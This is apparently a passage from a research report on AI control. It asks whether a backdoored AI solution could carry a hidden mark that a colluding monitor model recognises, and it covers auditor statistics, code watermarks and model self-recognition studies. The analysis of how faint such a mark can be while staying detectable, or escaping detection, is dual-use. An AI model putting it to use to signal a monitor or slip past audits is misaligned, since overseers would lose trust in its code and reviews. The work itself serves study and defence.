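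Google's standard is far stricter than that. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), no more than 10% of the warnings that a check adds to code reviews may be "effective false positives", meaning warnings on which developers take no action. These include correct warnings that developers ignore because they don't understand them. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and the team disables a check that gets too many "Not useful" clicks. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. Google accepts no effective false positives from checks that stop a program from compiling.

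A mark that matches by chance 0.1% of the time would only just meet the 10% limit for code reviews, while one that matches 5% of the time would fail it by a wide margin.

Other organisations accept a much larger share of false alarms when the bugs are important enough. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that 328 of 433 sampled warnings (76%) at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, were false. Developers still reviewed every warning by hand, and a second person checked the ones they dismissed.

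The open-source project curl, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, is an even closer match to the worked example. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15% to 16% of the security reports it receives turn out to be real vulnerabilities. The project considers this a good rate, having shut down its bug bounty in February 2026 after receiving a large number of much poorer reports. But false alarms can still create too much work at a rate the project considers good. *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes curl's Daniel Stenberg as saying that the project was receiving more than one report a day, that their quality was higher than ever, and that the pressure on its security team was unprecedented.

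Tolerance for false positives also depends on who receives the alarms. In March 2026, a poster on the Linux kernel mailing list wanted fewer false positives from Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes, before it began emailing reviews to memory-management developers. By May, the ext4 file system's developers had tried sending reviews only to each change's author and the maintainer, and they found the false-positive rate low enough, according to a later message on the same list. Neither message included a figure.

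Axelsson concluded from studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. The curl and Tencent cases suggest that this is too pessimistic for software, at least where a missed problem would do serious harm and someone is assigned to check every warning. A search that turned up 59 marked solutions, 9 of them backdoored, might well be worth the effort, but the developers would have to clear 50 honest solutions, and the search would still have missed one backdoored solution.

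### An auditor who knows which solutions were backdoored

Suppose an auditor has the 1,000 solutions, knows which 10 were backdoored, and wants to find out whether those 10 shared a mark. The auditor doesn't know what the mark would be, so they test 500 features, including loop types, name formats and comment styles. For each feature, they ask how likely it is that at least nine of ten solutions would have it by coincidence.

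Testing many features creates its own false positives. At the usual cut-off, a probability below 0.05, one test in twenty can be expected to succeed by chance. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives the chance of at least one false result in k independent tests as 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ, and calculates that this is 40% for ten tests. For 500 tests, at least one false result is nearly certain, and about 25 can be expected.

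The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *Etymologia* (2015) describes as dividing the cut-off by the number of tests. Here the new cut-off is 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001, which limits the chance of getting any false positives across all 500 tests to at most 5%.

If a share c of honest solutions has a feature, the probability that at least nine of ten have it by chance is

10 × c⁹ × (1 − c) + c¹⁰

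The first term is the probability of exactly nine matches, where any of the ten solutions could be the one that doesn't match, and the second is the probability that all ten match. If half of honest code has the feature, the total is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. This is far above the corrected cut-off, as it should be, because if all 500 features were this common, about five would match at least nine of the ten solutions by chance. If 5% of honest code has the feature, the probability is about 2 in 100 billion.

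The next table compares what the mark conveys to a reader with how surprising it looks to the auditor. In every row, nine of the ten backdoored solutions carry the mark.

| Chance-match rate | Honest solutions marked | Likelihood ratio | Share of marked solutions that are backdoored | Probability of nine or more matches in ten by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495 | 1.8 | 2% | 0.011 |
| 20% | 198 | 4.5 | 4% | 4 in a million |
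| 5% | about 50 | 18 | 15% | 2 in 100 billion |
| 1% | about 10 | 90 | 48% | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 900 | 90% | 1 in 10²⁶ |

For a marked solution to be more likely backdoored than not, a reader needs a feature with a chance-match rate below about 0.9%. The auditor's test succeeds at any rate up to about 29%, so any feature that is informative enough for the reader is also easy for this auditor to find afterwards. The auditor can tolerate more chance matches because they combine the evidence from ten solutions, while the reader has to judge each solution separately.

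Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as *CPMCGLM*, which describes a statistics package, points out. Code features overlap a lot. For instance, a `while` loop often comes with a counter variable, so testing for both is not really two separate attempts. The excess strictness makes the auditor more likely to miss a faint mark but does not produce extra false positives. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the features the auditor reports.

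### When the auditor's calculation fails

The tiny probabilities in the table should not be taken too literally. The National Academies chapter explains, for DNA, that a very small probability is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, though its size alone is no reason to doubt it. The auditor assumes that the labels are known, the solutions are independent, and the feature is on the list.

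In an experiment, the red team can label the backdoored solutions, but in real use somebody would first have to find them in some other way. Without labels, the auditor can only compare how often a feature appears in the whole batch with its usual rate in honest code. A mark with a 5% chance-match rate would appear in about 59 solutions instead of the expected 50, a difference that random variation alone could easily explain. A mark with a 0.1% rate would appear in about ten instead of one, which would still stand out. Even a few labels may not be enough. If the auditor knew of only three backdoored solutions, and all three had a feature found in 5% of honest code, the probability of that happening by chance would be 0.05³ = 0.000125, slightly too high to meet the corrected cut-off.

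**Independent solutions.** The formula multiplies probabilities as if the solutions were independent. If the ten backdoored solutions were near copies of one another, nine matches would be little more surprising than one. If all ten solve the same task, a feature with a 5% rate overall might be normal for that task, and nine matches in ten would then not be evidence of a signal. Measuring the rate on honest solutions to the same tasks guards against this. Examining the honest solutions that have the feature also helps, since they may have an obvious reason for it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recommends studying false positives closely in this way for intrusion detection, where researchers tend to concentrate on true positives.

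The test cannot find a feature that the auditor never measured. A longer list of features weakens the test only slightly. With 50,000 features instead of 500, the cut-off would fall to one in a million, and a probability of 2 in 100 billion would still be far below it. It would remain below the cut-off even with a billion features. The hard part is thinking of the right feature and writing a program to count it.

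The auditor and the reader also need an accurate chance-match rate, which is hard to measure for a rare feature. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 990 honest solutions has the feature. But finding none in 990 is also compatible with a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, only 75% of the marked solutions in the example would be backdoored, instead of 90%.

False positive rates can also vary widely around their average. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written code that its developers set to flag 1% of human-written files in their development data. On 19,445 files from before 2022, no version of the detector flagged more than 0.81% overall, but one flagged 4.31% of the files written in the programming language Dart. If a mark's chance-match rate rose from 0.81% to 4.31%, the share of marked solutions that are backdoored would drop from 53% to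 17%. The Dart figure is uncertain because it comes from only 255 files.

Even a sound result shows only that the feature and the backdoors occur together, and the backdoor itself may produce the feature. A program that misbehaves on particular inputs often needs an extra condition to recognise them, so backdoored solutions may test their input more than honest ones do, even if nobody intended a signal. Before calling such a feature a collusion signal, the auditor would have to compare the monitor's ratings of code with and without it.

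## What do code watermarks show about faint marks and false alarms?

A detector can count many common features together instead of relying on one. The best measurements of how well this works come from research on watermarks, the statistical marks that AI companies can put into generated code to check its origin later. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) notes that a company may need to trace vulnerable code to the model version that wrote it, or a university may want to know which model wrote a student's assignment. A mistake could mean accusing an innocent student, so watermark studies usually report a false-positive rate, the share of unmarked programs that a detector wrongly classes as marked.

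### How the green-list test works

*Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the standard test, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023 for ordinary text. A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every token in its vocabulary and choosing among those that score well. Just before each choice, a green-list watermark uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The watermark then adds a fixed bonus to every green token's score, so the model chooses green tokens more often.

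The lists change from token to token, so the finished code has no obvious favourite words. But a detector that can reproduce the random numbers can rebuild each list from the code alone, without running the model. It then takes four steps:

1. Find the expected share of green tokens in unmarked code, γ. This is 0.5 if the two lists are equally long.
2. Count the tokens in the program, T, and the green tokens among them, G.
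3. Calculate how many standard deviations the count lies above the expected number: z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).
4. Class the program as marked if z exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

If the green and red lists are the same size, an unmarked program of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A threshold of 2.33 standard deviations above the expected count gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. A 200-token program needs 117 green tokens, or 58.5%, to exceed it, and a 20-token program needs 16, or 80%. If a faint watermark raised the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%, the test would catch about 70% of the 200-token programs and 5% of the 20-token ones.

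The z-score is an approximation that becomes unreliable for small counts. For short programs it is better to calculate the exact probability that unmarked code would contain at least the observed number of favoured choices. This is the binomial p-value:

p = Σ C(N, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

Here N is the number of choices, C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i of them, and the sum runs from the observed count up to N. The detector labels the program as marked if p is below a cut-off such as 0.01.

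### Why short programs carry little evidence

Suppose that a watermark favours certain variable names, and that 55% of the names in unmarked code are favoured anyway. In a program with 10 names, nine or more will be favoured by chance 2.3% of the time:

10 × 0.55⁹ × 0.45 + 0.55¹⁰ = 0.023

In a program with 20 names, 18 or more will be favoured by chance only 0.09% of the time. This is 25 times rarer than in the shorter program, even though the proportion of favoured names is 90% in both.

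If the cut-off is 1%, a program with seven or fewer names can never count as marked, because all seven names would be favoured by chance 1.5% of the time. The table covers longer programs, assuming the watermark raises the share of favoured names from 55% to 80%.

| Names in the program | Favoured names needed | False-positive rate | Marked programs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cannot reach the cut-off | 0% | 0% |
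| 10 | 10 | 0.25% | 11% |
| 20 | 17 | 0.49% | 41% |
| 40 | 30 | 0.74% | 84% |

A single name is almost useless as evidence. A favoured name matches by chance 55% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.55, or about 1.5. A mark made of such common choices can still have few false positives, but only if the program has enough places to make them.

These calculations depend on knowing the expected share. If it were 62% instead of 55%, chance alone would produce nine or more favoured names out of 10 about 6% of the time, and 18 or more out of 20 about 0.6% of the time. The second figure is more than six times as high as before, so longer programs do not protect against a wrong baseline, even though they make the result look more certain.

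The formula also assumes that the choices are independent, but names in the same program often aren't. A programmer who calls one variable `max_value` may well call the next one `max_index`. If 10 names came in five pairs, and the two names in each pair were always either both favoured or both not favoured, all 10 would be favoured by chance 5% of the time, compared with 0.25% for independent names.

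### Favouring certain first letters

*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) tested a watermark very like this example. Most green-list schemes need access to a model's scores, which companies such as Google and Anthropic don't give their customers. PromptMark instead instructs the model to prefer names and comments that begin with certain letters, which a secret key determines. The detector calculates a p-value from the first letter of each name and comment, using the exact formula for fewer than 30 letters and the normal approximation for 30 or more.

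The expected share came from human-written solutions to MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems. Between 52% and 62% of names in those solutions already began with one of the 10 to 12 most common letters. Fahad and colleagues chose this range deliberately, since a longer list would make natural names easier to find but would match so much unmarked code that the test would lose power.

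They tried several versions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The simplest, static, gives the model a fixed list of letters and one attempt. The second, iterative, runs the tests and the detector on each attempt, and has the model try again if the code fails or the mark is too weak. The third does the same with an adaptive list of letters that are common in human code. The table shows the share of marked programs detected at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the share of programs that passed their tests.

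| Model and problems | Static: detected | Iterative: detected | Iterative: correct | Iterative, adaptive list: detected | Iterative, adaptive list: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, MBPP | 39.8% | 70.7% | 99.8% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Gemini, HumanEval | 16.0% | 75.0% | 97.9% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude, MBPP | 26.0% | 90.0% | 97.3% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Claude, HumanEval | 24.0% | 56.3% | 97.3% | 64.0% | 94.0% |

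A single instruction therefore left most marked programs undetected, even in the best setting. The iterative versions did much better, usually within two or three attempts. Part of this success arises because the loop retries based on the detector's p-value, which discards many of the programs that the detector would have missed.

The share of correct programs was three to nine percentage points lower with the adaptive list than with the fixed list. The watermark's overall effect on correctness is hard to measure because the unmarked programs are a strange baseline. Only about 65% of them passed on MBPP, far fewer than in any of the marked versions in the table. The marked versions may have done better because their more detailed instructions told the model to use the exact function name that the tests call.

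The adaptive list also suggests that a more natural mark can be easier to detect. Fahad and colleagues introduced it because the fixed list produced unnatural names, and detection rose in three of the four settings, probably because the common letters were easier for the models to use. A natural mark matches more honest code by chance, but if the writer can apply it more consistently, the likelihood ratio may still improve.

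For Gemini on MBPP, the static version had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected only 39.8% of marked programs. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false positives to be useful. The iterative versions had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.99, but the one at 0.90 detected only 56.3% of marked programs at a 1% false-positive rate.

Choi and colleagues found a similar gap when they reran STONE, a green-list watermark that leaves keywords and other syntax unmarked. Its AUROC was 0.87, but it detected only 42.8% of marked programs at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 60.4% at 5%. These figures may understate STONE's performance, because they were testing a competitor to their own scheme and corrected what they considered three errors in STONE's published software.

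Fahad and colleagues also ran their detector on code that the two models wrote without a watermark. It flagged between 1.8% and 4% of these programs at a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked programs. The HumanEval figures rest on only a few programs, but we would expect this result if models and people choose names differently. Fahad and colleagues recommend estimating the expected share from the code of the developer in question.

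### How strong a mark can be before the code breaks

A stronger mark is easier to detect, but strengthening one in code is difficult because there is often little choice about the next token. For example, after `for i` in Python, the next token is nearly always `in`. Yu and colleagues explain that a small bonus for green tokens changes nothing at such points, while a large one can force in a wrong token and break the program. Names and literal values allow more choice, as Improta and colleagues also found.

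Yu and colleagues' watermark gives a bonus only to tokens that the language's grammar allows at that point, and doubles the bonus for names and other content. They varied the watermark's strength and plotted the detector's performance, at a 1% false-positive rate, against the share of programs that were correct. The area under this curve, where 1 is the best possible score, was 0.860 for one model on HumanEval. It fell to 0.800 when they treated names and syntax alike.

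A larger bonus for names did not help. In a test on Java, the score fell steadily from 0.942 to 0.897 as Yu and colleagues raised the bonus for names from twice to five times the bonus for syntax. There is therefore a limit to how strong a watermark can usefully be, even in names, where code leaves the most room for choice.

### A mark that spells out an identifier

A green-list test gives one answer, marked or unmarked. Choi and colleagues' watermark instead spells out a 24-bit identifier of four characters, such as "gpt4". A program adds it to finished Python code by changing two kinds of features:

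- **Naming style.** Each variable name takes one of four formats (`max_length`, `maxLength`, `MaxLength` or `MAX_LENGTH`), and so carries two bits. Single-word names first get a suffix so that they can show a format.
- **Structure.** Eight pairs of equivalent forms carry one bit at each place where they occur. They include `x = x + 1` or `x += 1`, `a < b` or `b > a`, and a loop that builds a list or a list comprehension.

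A secret key assigns each of these places to a position in the identifier. When several places share a position, the detector takes a majority vote. An error-correcting code can then fill in a few positions that remain unclear. The detector reports a match only if it recovers the right identifier.

Choi and colleagues tested this on 1,750 files: 1,250 human solutions to programming contest problems and 500 files generated by GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. The detector recovered the identifier from every marked file. It gave no false positives on the same files without the mark, or on the marked files when it used the wrong key.

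If unmarked code produced random bits, it would match a particular 24-bit identifier about once in 17 million files. Finding zero false positives in 1,750 files can't confirm such a low rate, because that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. The false positive rate also depends on which identifier the company chooses. Ordinary Python tends to use the forms that the scheme reads as 0, such as `max_length`, so an identifier made mostly of zeros would probably match unmarked code more often than one with a mix of zeros and ones.

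The low false-positive rate requires a minimum program size. The identifier and its error correction need at least 32 bits. Files in the group that could only just hold them averaged about 42 lines, 12 variable names and 11 structural places. At the same density, Barkhordar and Thapa's MBPP solutions, which averaged 7 to 20 lines, would hold roughly 6 to 17 bits.

Some structural choices also arise far more often than others. In a group of longer files, averaging 94 lines, the order of operands in expressions such as `a + b` supplied about eight of the 22 structural places per file. Comparisons with Python's empty value, `None`, supplied 0.3, so most files had none. A mark that relies on a single rare choice therefore cannot be placed in most programs.

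A watermark with fewer bits fits into a shorter program, but unmarked code is more likely to match it by chance. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects watermarks with a trained neural network that reads four bits. Its threshold is a z-score of 1.645, which would normally give a false-positive rate of about 5%. With four bits, a program exceeds that threshold only if all four match, which random bits do one time in 16, or 6.25%. Lowering the threshold to three matches would raise that rate to 31%. Zhang and colleagues train the network to read unmarked code as the opposite of the expected message, which should make chance matches rarer.

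The average can also hide large differences between messages. Choi and colleagues built a Python version of SrcMarker, an older four-bit watermark, and found that it falsely detected some messages in unmarked code much more often than others. Its average false-positive rate was 6.25%, but the rate for the worst message was 27.6% on the shortest files.

Choi and colleagues' mark is rare in honest code but easy to see. In their example, the condition `num_val <= 1` becomes `1 >= NumVal`, which most Python programmers would find odd. Their five design goals do not include looking natural. By contrast, each first letter in PromptMark is unremarkable but also common in unmarked code.

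### When two marks can back each other up

*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts one copy of a watermark in a program's names and another in its structure. Its standard detector flags a program as watermarked if either copy is present. On HumanEval solutions by GPT-4, this detector found 99.39% of marked programs but also flagged 3.05% of unmarked ones. Requiring both copies produced no false positives.

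Checking for two copies of a mark generally involves a trade-off between detection and false positives. Suppose that each copy appears by chance in 2% of unmarked programs, that the detector finds each copy in 90% of marked programs, and that the copies are independent in both cases. Accepting either copy detects 99% of marked programs, with a false-positive rate of about 4%. Requiring both cuts the false-positive rate to 0.04% but lowers detection to 81%.

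Short programs limit this approach too. Nie and colleagues left out programs of fewer than five lines. When they tried a seven-bit watermark on 760 programs from APPS, another collection of coding problems, only 361 had enough places for it. ACW, an older scheme that relies only on structural changes, could mark three.

### A program with a key and a model reading text

A watermark detector is a program, or sometimes a trained network, with a key and a fixed test. It counts every relevant feature the same way each time, and its developers can choose a threshold that gives a known false-positive rate. A monitor is a language model reading text and has no such built-in threshold, so the only way to learn its false-positive rate is to show it many honest solutions.

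A monitor may also be worse than a detector at counting marks. If 17 out of 20 names are favoured ones, a detector measures exactly how strong that evidence is, while a monitor might notice one peculiar name and miss a slight excess of common ones. For a green-list watermark, the monitor would also have to reproduce a random number generator's output for every token, which is easy for a program but hardly possible by reading. The detection rates above are therefore better treated as a measure of the evidence in the marked code than as a forecast of what a monitor would find.

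A watermark normally goes into everything a model writes, and the detector separates that model's code from everyone else's. This would not help a monitor tell which of the policy's solutions are backdoored, because all of them would carry the watermark.

The scheme in *CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a watermark that a language model reads. GPT-4o marks functions by rewriting them with changes from a fixed list, which covers names, loops, arithmetic and code organisation. Each of four bits is 1 if the model makes a change and 0 if it leaves the code alone. To read the bits, GPT-4o compares the marked function with the original and works out which changes from the list would explain the differences.

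On a set of Java problems, it recovered 99.72% of the bits. From the marked code alone, it recovered 52.01%, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. This is only weak evidence that models read marks badly, because the marked code doesn't show whether, for example, a `while` loop came from a rewrite or from the original programmer. A signal defined by the loop itself would avoid this problem, but every honest solution with a `while` loop would also match it.

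Recovering the bits depended more on the fixed list than on which model did the reading. When GPT-4o chose its own changes instead of following the list, the reader recovered only 31.33% of the bits, even though it was also GPT-4o. With the list, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered at least 95% of the bits that GPT-4o had put in. These are all old models, and newer ones might do better without a list.

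Some studies have also tested whether people notice marks in code. *PuzzleMark* (2026) concerns marks in training data that let the owner check later whether somebody trained a model on the data. Participants looked at sets of 20 code samples, five of them marked. In the first round, they knew only that some samples might contain a mark. In the second, they also received details, such as that the mark involved joining variable names together, but they still flagged fewer than 32% of the marked samples. Flagging a quarter of all the samples at random would catch 25% of the marked ones on average.

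In a similar test in *DuCodeMark* (2026), participants flagged more samples when they had a technical description of the marking method. The description may have taught them to see the mark, or it may have made them more suspicious of all the code. The false-positive rate on clean samples would distinguish the two.

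## Do AI reviewers respond to style when nobody tells them what to look for?

A collusion signal works only if the monitor can interpret the mark. But style may also affect a monitor's ratings without any shared convention, either because the monitor identifies the code as its own or because some features make code look better or worse.

### Asking models which code is theirs

Barkhordar and Thapa ran the most detailed test on code. They gave the models no training or examples and didn't say which features would identify an author. Five models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) wrote solutions and later judged them. The problems came from MBPP, HumanEval and DS-1000, a collection of data-analysis tasks. Seven other models wrote more MBPP solutions so that the judges could also try to recognise other models' code.

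There were four tasks:

1. **Own code in a pair.** A model sees its own solution next to another model's solution to the same problem, and picks the one it wrote.
2. **A single solution.** A model sees one solution and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it.
3. **A named author.** A judge sees two solutions and the names of the two models that wrote them, and says which one a particular model wrote.
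4. **The better solution.** A model sees its own solution and another model's, with no information about authors, and picks the better one.

Guessing between two solutions is right half the time, but a score above 50% doesn't show that a model recognises its own style, because a very crude rule might do as well. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore applied seven such rules to the same pairs: choose the longer solution, the shorter one, the one with or without a docstring (a description at the top of a function), the one with or without type hints (labels for the kind of value a variable holds), or the one with more comment lines. They also trained a classifier on the solutions to see how much the code reveals about its author.

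### Single solutions

In the single-solution task, a third of the programs were the model's own. A model that always said no would be right 66.7% of the time without recognising anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving both groups equal weight:

BA = ½ × [P(yes | own) + P(no | other)]

A model that always answers "no" classifies none of its own programs correctly and all of the others correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Always answering "yes" also gives 50%. The table shows the results for HumanEval.

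| Model | Said yes to its own code | Said yes to other models' code | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 2% | 66.9% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 87% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 89% | 39.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31% | 24% | 59.1% | 53.3% |

Claude Haiku has much higher raw accuracy than Grok, but Grok has the highest balanced accuracy of the five models. Raw accuracy mostly reflects how readily a model answers yes. GPT-5 never answered yes for any of the 1,668 programs across the three collections, and it declined to answer for 5% to 10% of them, usually stating that it couldn't know. Raw accuracy counts these refusals as errors, so GPT-5 scored below the 66.7% it would have reached by always answering no.

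Across the five models and three collections, balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%. Only two of the 15 results, both Grok's, stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests. The best result was on DS-1000, where Grok answered yes for 89% of its own programs and 72% of the others. A "yes" from Grok therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which is almost no evidence of who wrote a program.

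### Pairs, and the pull of the longer solution

Scores were much further from 50% when the models could compare two solutions, but in both directions. These are some of the MBPP results:

| Model judging | Other author | Pairs in which the judge's own solution is longer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
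| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 64.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 29.3% |

Across the 14 combinations Barkhordar and Thapa tested, the correlation between the last two columns was 0.93. Claude Haiku seems to recognise its own code when the alternative is DeepSeek's, which is usually shorter. When the alternative is GPT-5's code, Claude Haiku usually picks that as its own.

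GPT-5's success at telling its own code from Grok's has a similarly simple explanation. GPT-5's MBPP solutions averaged 18 lines and all had a docstring, while Grok's averaged 7 lines and only 17% had one. Choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time, and choosing the one with a docstring would have been right 91.8% of the time. GPT-5 did worse than either rule. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, GPT-5 picked it 85.4% of the time.

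The 14 results share models and problems, so the correlation describes a pattern in these data rather than precisely estimating a wider one. The individual choices show the same pattern, with the model picking the longer solution in 59% to 87% of pairs in 12 of the 14 combinations. The exceptions were GPT-5 against Claude Haiku and against Gemini, where it scored 47.9% and 45.1%. Those two models also document nearly everything they write, so a docstring no longer helped.

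*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models tend to identify text as their own when they judge it to be better. The study measured this using each model's score on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Models recognised their own text very well when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. The difference in Arena scores explained between 23% and 34% of the variation in each model's accuracy.

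Quality explained only part of the models' accuracy. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against an equally strong author, 21 of 23 still came out above 50% on pairs. This looks more favourable to self-recognition than the results on code alone. However, they did not control for length, and two models with the same Arena score can write very different amounts, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from the same habit of claiming the longer text.

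### How a score below chance can reveal recognition

A judge that detects no difference between two styles would be right about half the time, so a score near 50% may mean that the judge detects none. A score far below 50% means that its answers depend on something that distinguishes the two authors.

The most extreme case came from the task with named authors, in which Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex pairs of solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and asked which one Opus had written. It was right for only 7.8% of the 257 pairs, so reversing its answers would have made 92.2% of them right. The two styles are easy to tell apart. Only 7 of Opus's 257 solutions had a docstring, and choosing the solution without one identifies Opus's code 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex usually attributed the solution with a docstring to Opus.

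A judge could also score low on one question by ignoring the name and always picking the solution it preferred. To check for this, Barkhordar and Thapa also asked which solution Gemini had written. A judge that can tell the styles apart should choose different solutions for the two names, one that ignores the names should choose the same solution both times, and one that guesses should choose different solutions half the time.

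| Judge | Pair of authors | Different solutions for the two names, both right | Different solutions, both wrong | Same solution for both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Any | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.0% | 68.1% | 24.9% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 60.8% | 10.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 7.1% | 2.7% | 90.2% |

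In two-thirds of the pairs, GPT-5.3-Codex told the two solutions apart but attributed each to the wrong model. Gemini scored low for a different reason. It attributed the longer, documented solution to whichever model the question named, so it identified DeepSeek's code only 27.1% of the time.

The judge may have swapped the names because of a stereotype. Claude Haiku 4.5 put a docstring in 98% of its MBPP solutions, so a judge might reasonably believe that Claude models document their code, and be wrong about Opus. Or the judge may have considered Opus the stronger model and attributed the more polished solution to it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. In both cases, the judge saw the difference in style but didn't know what it meant, which is information that a convention between two models would supply.

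Judges can also pick up cues that nobody planned. In an early version of the task, the prompt listed the authors' names in the same order as their solutions. Eight of ten runs scored between 86% and 99%, because the judge could match the first name to the first solution. Barkhordar and Thapa noticed the mistake and discarded those runs.

Another accidental cue appeared in the code itself. Codestral 2508, a coding model, ended 79 of its 257 answers with the wrong formatting marker, which left a stray line in the program. GPT-5 had to pick out Codestral's program from pairs in which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the other. It was right for 72.2% of the pairs with a stray line and 50.0% of the rest. GPT-5 may have associated the line with Codestral, or just assumed that the tidier program came from the OpenAI model. Its overall score on this pair of models, 57.3%, was not significant after correction,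 so the result is only suggestive.

### What normalisation removed

To find out what the judges were relying on, Barkhordar and Thapa normalised the MBPP solutions. A program deleted all docstrings, comments and type hints, renamed local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and put the code in a standard layout. For all five main models, the rewritten solutions passed and failed the same problems as before. Barkhordar and Thapa then repeated 12 of the recognition tests on the normalised code. The table shows six of these tests, with the accuracy of the best simple rule and the trained classifier on the same code.

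| Judge | Code to find | Other author | Judge before | Judge after | Best rule after | Classifier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Its own | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 45.2% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Its own | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 85.9% | 93.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Its own | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 84.0% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash's | GPT-5 | 76.2% | 57.8% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
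| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5's | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 46.5% | 51.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6's | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.8% | 39.2% | 72.0% | 80.4% |

After normalisation, ten of the 12 results fell between 44% and 58%, none significantly different from chance after correction. Both high and low scores moved towards chance, as we would expect if the deleted features had been driving them. The results for Claude Haiku and Opus stayed below chance because normalisation does not equalise length. Claude Haiku still picked the longer solution in 64.5% of its pairs with GPT-5, although its own solution was longer in only 16% of them.

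Before normalisation, GPT-5.3-Codex identified Gemini 2.5 Flash's code 76.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the best simple rule. This was the one clear case of a judge using something the rules didn't capture. After normalisation, GPT-5.3-Codex's rate fell to 57.8%, which suggests that the signal it used was also mostly in the comments, names, type hints or layout.

The trained classifier could still separate most pairs of authors. Its accuracy on normalised code ranged from 58% to 96%, compared with 74% to 100% on the original code. It was most accurate on pairs that included GPT-5, and close to chance on a few others.

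Both results can be true because they measure different things. The classifier's score shows that the code still contains information about its author. The classifier learned from solutions labelled with their authors, by counting short sequences of characters and finding which ones each model uses more. A judge had no labelled examples and could use only what it already associated with a model's name or with its own work, which seems to be mainly obvious features such as documentation.

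Normalisation leaves habits such as whether a function handles an empty list separately. A judge can see such a check without knowing which author writes it more often. GPT-5 also failed to use length, which was an easy clue. Its normalised solutions were longer than Grok's in about 85% of pairs, but it picked its own only 45.2% of the time.

A monitor that knows what a collusion signal looks like has an advantage over these judges because it does not have to guess which feature matters. Their near-chance scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor could read an agreed mark. Training can also give a model the knowledge it lacks. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported nearly perfect self-recognition in text summaries after fine-tuning (further training on examples). St. Amand and colleagues trained three models on a small set of labelled examples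 and found that the skill carried over to new formats and subjects, though least reliably to code, where accuracy sometimes fell.

The normalisation experiment has other limits. The results near 50% do not rule out that models have a moderate ability to recognise their own code, because the margins of error extend up to 14 points from chance. Normalisation also made as many as a third of some authors' pairs identical, and those had to be left out. It removed every cue at once, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five tested, so stronger models might do better.

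### Do models favour their own code?

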